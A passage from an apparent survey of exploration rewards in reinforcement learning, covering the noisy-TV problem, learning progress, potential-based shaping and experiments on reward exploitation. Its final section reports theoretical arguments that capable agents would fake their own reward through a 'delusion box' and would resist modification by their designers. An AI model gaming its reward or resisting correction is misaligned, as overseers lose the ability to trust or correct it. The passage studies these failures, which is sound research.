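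Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV problem in these games, so they built a test for it. In a 3D maze of nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. PPO with only this task reward did not find the goal in any trial. With a prediction-error reward added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features, though some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

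The remote control explains why inverse-dynamics features did not help. Static that flickers by itself contains no information about the agent's last action, so the features can leave it out. A change of channel reveals that the agent pressed the button, and to detect it the network needs features that differ between channels. Through those features, the unpredictable picture affects the reward again.

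The same problem appeared in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of trap-filled rooms where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Burda and colleagues tested RND on a version that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. An agent with a prediction-error reward ended up going back and forth between two rooms, because near the boundary it could never predict which room it would be in next. It scored 400 on average, compared with 2,497 for PPO without an exploration reward and 8,152 for RND. The average human score is 4,753.

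RND does better because f always gives the same output for the same screen. The agent may not know which room comes next, but both rooms soon become familiar. This protection fails if the noise takes too many forms to become familiar. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the next screen with a randomly chosen photograph. This action trapped both agents with RND and agents with inverse-dynamics features.

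### Learning progress

The oldest remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Its predictions of a television showing random images don't improve with practice, so watching one yields no reward on average.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, present a recent version, Learning Progress Monitoring. The system updates its prediction model at regular intervals. A second network estimates how large the previous model's error would have been for a given observation and action, and the reward is

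b = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

The second network is needed because individual errors are noisy. Comparing the two models on a single prediction could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Under simplifying assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. These results do not rule out a larger reward for a smaller gain, although they describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain.

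The experiments used three versions of a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. One had no noise, one had a wall showing random pixels, and one replaced the view with a random photograph when the agent stood still. Across all three, the method reached 1,348 places on average, 95 more than the next best method. In the noise-free maze alone, a method that rewards distance from previously visited states did slightly better.

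The downside of ignoring noise is clearer in Hou and colleagues' test with a simulated car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, the agent could take an extra action that froze the car and returned a random observation.

| Exploration reward | Cells reached without noise (%) | Cells reached with noise (%) |
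|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from past states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise reduced exploration least for learning progress, but three of the other methods here explored more than learning progress when there was no noise. The results come from five random seeds, and with noise, the gap between the top two methods is smaller than the spread between runs.

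### Noise estimation and hindsight

Mavor-Parker and colleagues kept prediction error as the reward but subtracted an estimate of the noise. Their network predicts both the next screen and its own expected squared error, σ̂², and the reward is the actual squared error minus η·σ̂², where η is a weight. They tested this in a grid of rooms where one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This noise made an agent rewarded for prediction error alone explore far fewer states, but had almost no effect on the agent with the noise estimate.

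The network has to learn to estimate the noise before it can subtract it. In a simple image-prediction test by Hou and colleagues, this method favoured random transitions for about 400 training steps before its reward for them disappeared, whereas learning progress settled after about 150. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that noise estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, where an exploring agent needs them most.

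Jarrett and colleagues measure how well the agent can explain an outcome afterwards. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can explain it afterwards by inferring that the die showed one to five. One network takes each outcome and produces a summary of what was unpredictable about it. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this summary, and the reward depends mainly on its error. If the summary could copy the outcome, the reconstruction would always succeed and the agent would have no reason to explore, so training also penalises any information in the summary that the state and action already reveal.

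For a television, the summary can record the channel, so the reward disappears once the agent knows how each channel looks. In a maze where one action produced random pixels, an ordinary curious agent chose that action endlessly and RND did much worse than it had without the noise, but the hindsight agent explored as well as before. In Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, the hindsight agent found most of the rooms without using the game's score, while the algorithm it was built on made almost no progress. The two did equally well when actions did not repeat. Most of these results come from only three random seeds.

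Bank Heist shows how hard such traps can be to spot. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. A curious agent kept driving in and out while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would appear or when the dynamite would explode. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that this agent scored highly, because banks sometimes appeared on top of its car, but covered much less of the maze. Subtracting the noise increased its coverage and lowered its score. Jarrett and colleagues used the score to measure exploration, and found that their hindsight agent scored far higher than an ordinary curious agent. The algorithms differ, but a researcher looking only at the score would have judged the trap harmless in the first experiment and severe in the second.

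### Rewarding low surprise

*SMiRL* (2019) rewards the agent for avoiding surprise. The reward for each observation o is log p(o), where p is a model of what the agent has seen so far in the episode. In an unstable environment, this reward can produce complex behaviour because the agent has to act to keep its surroundings predictable. Adding it to a task reward can also help when the disasters to avoid are surprising.

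In a quiet environment, the same reward gives the agent no reason to do anything. An agent facing a blank wall already sees what its model predicts, so turning around can only lower its reward. Researchers call this the dark room problem. The agent's behavior also depends on what counts as an observation. If designers leave out a sensor, the agent has no reason to control what that sensor would have measured.

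Fickinger and colleagues combined the two opposing rewards by having two policies take turns controlling one agent. The Control policy receives a reward of log p(o) on its turns, and the Explore policy receives the negative of Control's total reward on its next turn. Explore is therefore rewarded for leaving the agent where Control cannot easily get back to something familiar. Leading the agent to a television gets Explore little reward if Control can walk away from it. In their illustrative example, Control learns to pick up a key and lock the door to a room full of randomly moving objects so that Explore can't go in. They prove that this contest leads the agent to cover all the underlying states if enough low-noise states are within reach.

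### Dancing with skulls

Even a reward that handles noise well can draw an agent to something its designers did not intend. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their RND agent had collected all the task rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, which they called "dancing with skulls". In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in Pitfall!, another game full of hazards.

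Burda and colleagues suggest that this behaviour arose because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so are rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience. An agent can stand on solid ground indefinitely, but a jump over a skull lasts a moment and often ends in death. The network f̂ is therefore trained less on screens that show the jump, and its error on them stays high. In a recording of one episode, many of the spikes in reward came when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle, which fits this explanation. It is still tentative, because the researchers observed the behaviour by watching the agent play and did not test whether making dangerous states less rare would stop it.

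The agent's exploration return also continued after it lost the game, which may have contributed. Burda and colleagues chose this because an agent that loses all future exploration reward when it dies may become too cautious, and the agents did find more rooms this way. With this design, an agent that dies loses only the time it spends going through the familiar opening again. The researchers did stop the task return at the end of each game. Otherwise, an agent could have collected a reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this.

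The agent was much less likely to pursue opportunities that required planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them earlier on doors that give an immediate reward. The exploration reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost immediate reward, and the agent rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

### Do exploration rewards beat simple randomness?

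Many of the successes come from Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is unusually hard. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several exploration rewards under equal conditions in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each reward to Rainbow, a strong algorithm for Atari games, trained the agent for 200 million frames, and tuned the reward's settings only on Montezuma's Revenge. The baseline was ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action that looks best except for a small share of random moves, here reduced to 1 per cent early in training.

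In Montezuma's Revenge, ε-greedy did poorly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points. The best, an early version of pseudo-counts, reached about 5,000. In the other games that researchers consider hard to explore, Ali Taïga and colleagues saw no visible difference between ε-greedy and the exploration rewards, except in Gravitar, where ε-greedy was clearly better.

On easier games, the exploration bonuses did not help and sometimes hurt performance. Pseudo-counts lowered the final score in every one of these games except Seaquest, while RND and prediction error only matched ε-greedy. The researchers attribute the harm to bonuses distorting the reward the agent is meant to maximise, which can happen unless the bonus has a special form that leaves the best policy unchanged. NoisyNets, which adds randomness to the network's weights and does not change the reward, gave the most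 consistent results across games.

This comparison suggests that some of the progress credited to exploration rewards came from better learning algorithms. Researchers originally classified these games as hard because an older algorithm with ε-greedy failed at them, and Rainbow with ε-greedy did much better. The comparison is compatible with RND's high score in Montezuma's Revenge, because Burda and colleagues trained most of their agents for 1.97 billion frames, about ten times as long as Ali Taïga and colleagues did, and used other techniques that the later study left out.

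### The alarm machine

Experiments don't settle whether an agent moves towards noise because its training went badly or because noise earns it the most reward. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, addressed this by calculating the best policies exactly.

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the alarm never ringing. At the start, it makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but a display then stays off. If it plays, it doesn't get the answer, but the display stays on and responds to its button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can't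 learn anything from it. Either way, the agent can hear the alarm if it rings.

Viteri and colleagues call one policy a better explorer than another if its record can be used to reconstruct the other's, but not the reverse. By this definition, inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it can simulate what the display would have shown, and it has heard the same alarm. An agent that played cannot reconstruct the answer it would have got by inspecting. The alarm may still ring after any length of silence, so in the worst case the agent can do no better than guess, with an error of one half.

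| Reward | What earns it | Best choice at the alarm machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts | observations that have occurred less often | Play, for any fixed length of 64 steps or more |
| Surprise (two versions) | observations the agent thought unlikely | Play, at every discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | being able to influence a later observation | Play, at every discount factor below 1 |
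| Information gain; Brier | changes in the agent's beliefs | Inspect, at every finite length and every discount factor below 1 |
| Hellinger; Absolute | changes in the agent's beliefs, measured in other ways | Inspect, with or without discounting |

The surprise reward shows the problem most clearly. The first observation brings two bits of surprise whether the agent inspects or plays. If it inspects, one bit is the answer about the alarm and the other is a random colour, while if it plays, both bits are random. These rewards are equal, so the choice depends on what comes later. A live display brings one more bit each time it shows something and a dark display brings none, so the agent plays. A more patient agent also plays, because playing is at least as rewarding at every step.

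A count-based reward favours the display because it shows more variety. Each repetition of an observation earns less than the one before, so the agent gains by spreading its time over several kinds of observation. Viteri and colleagues derive bounds for the total reward over 1,000 steps: at most about 65 for inspecting and at least about 85 for playing. Over an unlimited run without discounting, every policy's total is infinite, so the reward no longer distinguishes between policies.

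Information gain and the Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the agent's beliefs, also stop favoring inspection over play in an unlimited run without discounting. An agent that plays will eventually hear any alarm that is going to ring, and as the silence continues it becomes nearly certain that none will. Its total information gain approaches two bits, the same as for an agent that inspects. This problem depends on there being infinitely many possible delays. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, any strictly better explorer earns a higher undiscounted total of either reward.

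The Hellinger and Absolute rewards favour inspection even in an unlimited run, but in another example they give the agent an incentive to learn less, although they depend entirely on changes in its beliefs. The agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The Absolute reward adds up the sizes of all the changes in the agent's beliefs. Without discounting, learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three in stages earns 3. The Hellinger reward also favours the slower, less complete option, by 1.76 to 1.5. Information gain favours learning all four, by four bits to three.

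Other rewards fail in small examples where one action reveals an unknown bit and another gives only noise:

- Under the theory of behaviour that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed, which values varied actions and varied outcomes, the best policy chooses the revealing action only one time in three. The noisy action has two equally likely outcomes, so the exponential tilt gives it twice the weight.
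- If the reward is for spreading time evenly over states, the best policy always chooses the random move.
- A method that rewards an agent for developing distinguishable skills chooses the revealing action at most half the time.
- Compression progress, a form of learning progress, rewards an agent for finding shorter descriptions of its past observations. For any fixed way of compressing them, there is some arrangement of two buttons in which a best policy never presses the informative one. Other best policies might still press it.

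Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that is always higher for a strictly better explorer, but no algorithm can compute it in general. In 22 small planning problems, a simplified version left less error than the Brier reward in 18, tied in two and did worse in two. An earlier benchmark showed no wins over the Brier reward, so the practical advantage is uncertain.

All these results describe perfect optimisers that already know the possible worlds and how likely each one is. They don't show what an agent would do partway through training, or how quickly it would settle on the display. A learning agent might inspect the machine many times before it comes to prefer playing, so its training data could contain the answer even though the trained agent never looks for it. The proofs cover only the rewards that Viteri and colleagues define, including a simple counter with four categories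 and a forecaster with correct probabilities. They don't establish what RND or Learning Progress Monitoring would do at the same machine.

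## Can an exploration reward leave the original goal unchanged?

An added reward leaves the best policies for a task unchanged if its discounted total is the same whatever the agent does. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of rewards with this property, now known as potential-based shaping. Exploration rewards in their usual form lack this property, and researchers have tried several ways to add it.

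### Potential-based shaping

The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and at each step the agent receives the discounted change in that score:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these rewards are added up over T steps, the middle terms cancel:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with bounded potentials, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Every policy's return then falls by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so their ranking doesn't change.

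The cancellation also means that an agent gains no extra reward by going in loops. Suppose γ = 0.99, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Moving from A to B adds 0.99 to the reward. Moving back adds −1, which becomes −0.99 after discounting, so the round trip adds nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the failure that prompted the theorem. An agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained to ride a bicycle in 1998 received a reward for progress and learned to circle, collecting the reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal.

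Tasks that end need one more condition, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer vanishes. If an episode can end at an exit with potential 0 or a trapdoor with potential 2, the agent gains up to 1.98 in extra reward by choosing the trapdoor. The usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any other reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, there is some environment in which adding it changes the best policy, unless it merely rescales the task reward.

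### A bonus that depends only on the state

A simple bonus for being in certain states is not potential-based, and it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent chooses at each step whether to be in state A, which gives a task reward of 1, or state B, which gives nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always staying in A gives a discounted return of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 2 for each step in B, always staying in B gives 200, so the best policy is to stay in B and earn no task reward.

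If the designer instead sets Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(A) = 0, moving from A to B earns a shaping reward of 1.98, but each later step in B brings a penalty of 0.02. If the agent stays in B forever, the discounted penalties add up to 1.98. The agent therefore gains nothing from the shaping by staying in B, and A remains the better choice.

A bonus that depends only on the state can change how policies rank, because different policies can visit different states and so collect different totals. In an appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration*, Malomgré and Simoens (2025) argue that such a bonus can't affect the ranking, because its total depends only on which states the agent visits. Their conclusion doesn't follow, because the policy determines which states those are.

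Malomgré and Simoens illustrate a pitfall with six states in a row. The early states give a bonus of 1 per visit, and the last gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. Going straight to the last state earns at most 14, while stepping back and forth among the early states forever is worth about 100 at γ = 0.99. They describe an agent that does this as stuck, but it has found the best policy for the combined reward. They suggest shrinking the bonus to zero during training as one remedy.

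### Why novelty rewards fall outside the theorem

A count-based bonus is smaller on the agent's second visit to a room than on its first, even if the agent enters from the same place by the same action. The bonus therefore depends on the agent's history, not only on the state, action and next state, so the 1999 theorem on potential-based reward shaping doesn't cover it.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves, measured when it leaves, and adds the potential of the next state, measured when it arrives, so the terms still cancel. In episodic tasks, however, the final potential must not depend on what the agent did. One way to ensure this is to take back the whole bonus when the episode ends. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to this in *BAMDP Shaping* because what an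 agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next.

### Treating learning as part of the problem

An alternative is to make the agent's knowledge part of the state. In a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a state consists of the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. A learning algorithm is then a policy for this larger problem, and exploring is worthwhile when it leads to a more valuable state of knowledge.

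They illustrate this with a caterpillar on a weed that gives 21 units of food per step. Crawling to a nearby bush uses 5 units, and the bush has a 10 per cent chance of giving 150 per step and a 90 per cent chance of giving nothing. At γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, while moving to the bush and staying there even if it is empty is worth 280. Moving to the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600, so the caterpillar should go and look. Many common algorithms in effect compare only the first two options, because they evaluate fixed policies and ignore what the agent could do after learning more.

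Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a BAMDP state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth given only the agent's initial beliefs. The value of information is how much the agent's observations have changed that worth. Watching static adds no value of information, because nothing on the screen helps the agent earn more reward. In their account, rewards based on prediction error and visit counts are meant to signal the value of information, while a reward for being near a goal is meant to signal the value of opportunity. Each misleads the agent when it doesn't match the value it is meant to signal.

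They define a potential φ over histories and give the agent a bonus of γφ(new history) − φ(old history). They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave unchanged which learning algorithm is best if and only if it has this form.

The guarantee applies directly to meta-learning, where one system trains another to learn well. In one test, the trained agent had ten pulls on two levers, one paying out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Without an added reward, the system at first produced agents that explored too much. A potential equal to the number of pulls on whichever lever paid out first corrected this sooner, and training still reached the best strategy. Adding that number directly as a reward produced agents that kept pulling that lever even when it was the worse one.

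### Bounded potentials that never fall

Most reinforcement learning optimises a policy for a single episode, repeated many times. The potential φ carries over between episodes, so a policy can still earn extra reward by raising φ before the episode ends. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require that φ be bounded and never decrease during training. Large increases in φ must then eventually run out, so for any margin ε, after some point in training, any policy that maximises the combined reward has a task return within ε of the best possible.

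In one experiment, an agent chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. When its exploration bonus was based on a potential equal to the number of different levers it had tried, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the rewarded one. With a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, it kept alternating between the rewarded lever and others.

The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once φ has levelled off at a positive value, each further step reduces the reward by (1 − γ)φ, so an agent could gain by finishing early. To prevent this, the designers must apply all the remaining deductions when an episode ends.

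The theorem does not limit how long the bonus can take to become harmless. For example, a count of the distinct images seen so far on a television would satisfy both conditions if the number of possible images were finite, but with a million images the count could keep rising for most of a training run.

### The television and the car in the valley

Prediction error can't serve directly as a potential of this kind, because it rises when the agent looks at a noisy television and falls when it looks away. Lidayan and colleagues replaced it with two potentials:

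- The first depends only on the current state and equals the error of a fixed prediction model, much as in RND. Ordinary potential-based shaping ensures that the agent can't profit by staying where this error is high.
- The second equals the best accuracy so far of the agent's learned model on a fixed set of transitions, smoothed over time. Watching static can't raise it indefinitely.

Designers can refresh the fixed model and the set of transitions from time to time, provided the model never changes within an episode and the set stays the same long enough for the accuracy to level off.

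The test used eight states in a row with a reward at the far end. Near the start, a "watch TV" action moved the agent at random between two neighbouring states. With a large enough weight on ordinary prediction error, the agent reliably learned to watch TV and earned almost no task reward. With the two potentials, it found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus and kept collecting it. The setup favoured the potentials, because the researchers set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them larger in the half of the row that contained the reward.

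Their larger test was Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts 200 steps unless the car reaches the goal. Lidayan and colleagues trained PPO with three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom:

| Bonus | Result over ten seeds |
|---|---|
| Current distance, paid at every step | The car climbed further early in training, then learned to avoid the goal |
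| Current distance as an ordinary potential | The optimum was safe, but the bonus didn't help learning |
| Greatest distance so far, smoothed, as a potential over histories | The car learned to reach the goal sooner and kept doing so |

The first bonus was four times the distance, so when the average distance exceeded 0.25, the bonus outweighed the time penalty and reaching the goal reduced the total reward. This is the same reward inflation, but with a bonus for position instead of entropy. The second bonus may have failed because the car has to roll back down to gain speed, and the bonus penalized it for doing so. A bonus based on the greatest distance so far would avoid this penalty, because that distance doesn't fall when the car rolls back.

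### Subtracting, fading or correcting the bonus

Other researchers keep an existing exploration reward and try to stop it from changing which policies are optimal. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) lets the agent collect its bonus throughout an episode and subtracts the total at the last step. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can subtract bonuses earlier, for example a fixed number of steps after the agent receives each one. Both methods guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same only if episodes end and bonuses don't depend on the agent's later actions.

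*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the exploration reward. The agent trained with PBIM never scored a point, because the penalties that repay the bonuses at the end of an episode wrecked learning. These penalties have to be large enough to offset discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires a final penalty of about 23,000.

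GRM worked best with a delay of one step but still scored significantly below plain RND. At that delay, the repayment is only about 1 per cent larger than the bonus, so exploding penalties can't explain the gap. More likely, the method removes most of the encouragement to explore. If the bonus adds up to the same total whatever the agent does, a far-sighted agent has no reason to seek novelty, and any benefit has to come from the timing of rewards during learning.

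Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) gradually removes the exploration bonus. Forbes and colleagues reduced it steadily, reaching zero halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus neared zero and never recovered. Removing it restored the original optimum, but the agents had no policy that could earn the game's rewards without the bonus.

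Forbes and colleagues' own method, ADOPS, adjusts the exploration bonus only when the bonus would change whether an action rates as worse than the agent's current policy. The agent estimates future task reward and future exploration reward separately. If an action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the bonus where necessary, just enough to keep the action worse when both rewards are counted. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep the action at least as good overall. The total exploration reward can therefore still depend on what the agent does, and the agent can keep receiving it indefinitely.

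The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when changing one action would clearly be better. Early in training the estimates are poor, so the researchers also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. That version did best and scored significantly higher than plain RND over 20 runs each. Every version of ADOPS beat PIES, PBIM and GRM.

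EIPO (Chen et al., 2022) automatically raises the weight of the exploration bonus when the agent needs to explore and lowers it when the agent doesn't. Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO needs additional neural networks and doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

### Measuring changes in behaviour

Scores alone can't show whether a bonus has changed how an agent acts. In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) compared behaviour directly on five MiniGrid maps. These are small grid worlds where the agent receives a reward only for completing the task, and a larger one for finishing sooner. They trained PPO with no exploration reward and with rewards based on visit counts, the policy's entropy, or prediction error with inverse-dynamics features. They also trained it with a GRM version of each exploration reward, and ran every combination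 ten times.

Policy divergence measures how differently a trained agent and the agent that had no bonus divide their time among the grid cells. Both agents ran for 5,000 steps on each of ten layouts. The divergence is the sum of the absolute differences between their shares of time in each cell. It is 0 if the agents divide their time identically and 2 if they visit no cells in common. Half the divergence is the share of one agent's time that would have to move to other cells to match the other agent's.

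| Exploration reward | DoorKey (small) | Empty | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Visit counts with GRM | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Entropy with GRM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prediction error | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Prediction error with GRM | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

GRM brought the agent closer to the baseline in five of the twelve comparisons and moved it further away in seven. Its largest success was with the entropy reward on RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one. Agents trained with the plain entropy reward went to the red door and ignored the blue one, but adding GRM led them to open both, though they moved erratically and only seven of the ten runs came close to the best policy. On the empty map, GRM nearly doubled the agent's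 divergence from the baseline when the reward was based on visit counts.

A high divergence isn't necessarily bad, because the baseline was often imperfect. Without a bonus, two of the ten agents failed to learn on small DoorKey, and two failed on RedBlueDoors. On the empty map, the entropy agent diverged by 0.77 partly because it had learned a more direct route. Two agents trained with no bonus would also differ from each other, and without a figure for that difference, it's hard to say how much of a divergence of 0.3 or 0.4 comes from the exploration reward.

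The task returns were mixed as well. On small DoorKey, all three bonuses helped agents reach the top reward earlier, but adding GRM delayed this. On FourRooms, where both the start and the goal vary, every bonus lowered the average return except entropy with GRM. The agents seem to have kept exploring rooms instead of heading for the goal. The fifth map, a larger DoorKey, is missing from the table because most agents never learned it. Only the visit-count bonus worked there, in four of ten runs without GRM and six of ten with it.

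Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a guarantee about the best policy may mean little when training stops before the agent gets close to that policy. Their settings imply about two million steps per run, although the paper also gives totals of 10 and 20 million.

### An unchanged optimum and a failed agent

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to every potential can make the shaping more or less useful for learning, even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies. The constant affects whether a step earns a positive or negative reward, and how that reward compares with the agent's initial value estimates.

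Many algorithms learn repeatedly from stored transitions, which causes a different difficulty. Bahrpeyma points out that if the potential has changed since a transition was stored, updating only one of the two terms in its shaping reward breaks the cancellation. Updating both preserves the cancellation for the current potential, but the agent then faces a series of changing problems, and the theorems don't establish that it will learn to solve them.

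*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes the clearest case of agents failing at a task that their reward still favoured. In an earlier study, Metoyer had given agents a bonus for satisfying simulated needs and an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it was optimal under the combined reward.

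In the new study, Metoyer tested whether an automated search would find a more robust bonus. Each candidate bonus defined four needs, which the agent satisfied by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, or opening or closing a door or box. The bonus at each step was the fall in total need. After 1,560 training runs on two MiniGrid tasks, Metoyer selected the best candidate from each of two search methods. One of these two candidates also helped on a task that was not used in the search, raising the average success rate over training from 0.004 to 0.457. A bonus Metoyer had tailored to the events in that task reached 0.768.

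After publicly recording a prediction that learning would collapse, Metoyer retrained agents from scratch on small DoorKey using the first of these rewards, with and without a free reset action. With the reset action, the average success rate fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from all 20 to 4. Agents with no bonus had averaged 0.286, though with different random seeds.

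The best policy almost certainly still included solving the task. This bonus is close in form to potential-based shaping, and its total over an episode can't exceed 0.640. An agent could press reset once, collect the full bonus, and then earn the task reward. Agents with the reset action collected 0.637 per episode from the bonus, only slightly more than the 0.592 that agents without the reset action collected.

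Late in training, the failed agents pressed reset on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven actions would, and their policies were still highly random. A plausible explanation is that the reset button stopped the bonus from guiding agents towards the goal. Without the button, agents satisfied their needs by picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. Once they could satisfy the same needs by pressing reset, those steps no longer earned any extra reward. The search could not have rejected a reward for this weakness, because none of its training environments contained the button.

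## What would a highly capable agent do with a reward for knowledge or influence?

The agents with the reset button failed because they never learned the best policy for their reward. A more capable agent would come closer to that policy, so its behaviour would depend more on what the reward favours. Several theorists have worked out what an agent that plans perfectly would do with a reward for knowledge or for influence over future events.

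### Why a knowledge-seeker has no use for fake observations

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and an agent's sensors. At each step, the agent can send the box a program that rewrites the next observation. Their agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and picks the best plan given its history.

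Three of the four agents use the box. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r̄) to the box's existence, if not sooner. For r̄ = 0.5, this threshold is 67 per cent. An agent with a goal defined by observations fakes the observations that count as success. An agent rewarded for correct predictions feeds itself a sequence it can easily predict.

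The fourth agent seeks knowledge. Its score is minus the total prior probability of the environments still consistent with its history, so it gains by ruling environments out. If it programs the box to show a row of zeros, every environment that contains a working box will produce zeros, so seeing them rules out none of these environments. Orseau explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can't add new knowledge to its surroundings because it already knows what it would add.

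Ring and Orseau present this as an argument, not a theorem, and it depends on where the score comes from. Their knowledge-seeker computes its own score from its whole history. With the exploration rewards researchers use in practice, the training system computes a number and passes it to the learning algorithm. A capable agent that planned to maximise that number would be in the same position as the reinforcement learning agent, and could gain by overwriting it, even if knowledge itself can't be faked.

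The second half of their paper lets the environment change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement learning agent then acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The box already gives it the maximum reward, so it only has to protect the code that keeps the box running. Survival isn't the knowledge-seeking agent's only goal, because staying intact teaches it nothing. But it still has to stop the environment from modifying it, since a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions. That gives it a reason to resist changes by its designers too.

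Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. They judged an agent by whether it does what its utility function was meant to make it do, and the knowledge-seeking agent does well by that standard. They didn't examine how its pursuit of knowledge would affect anyone living in the environment it studies.

### Noise and traps

The 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic environments, because in stochastic ones it has the noisy-TV problem. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaces that agent's score with expected information gain. It proves that the new agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take.

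*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, uses a grid world with a noise source to reproduce the contrast between seeking surprise and seeking information. But both kinds of agent eventually act optimally in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

Orseau and colleagues also proved that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent rewarded only for accurate predictions might enter a trap where every action produces the same observation, since its predictions would then be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to being in such a trap because it has nothing left to learn there.

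### When thorough exploration ends in destruction

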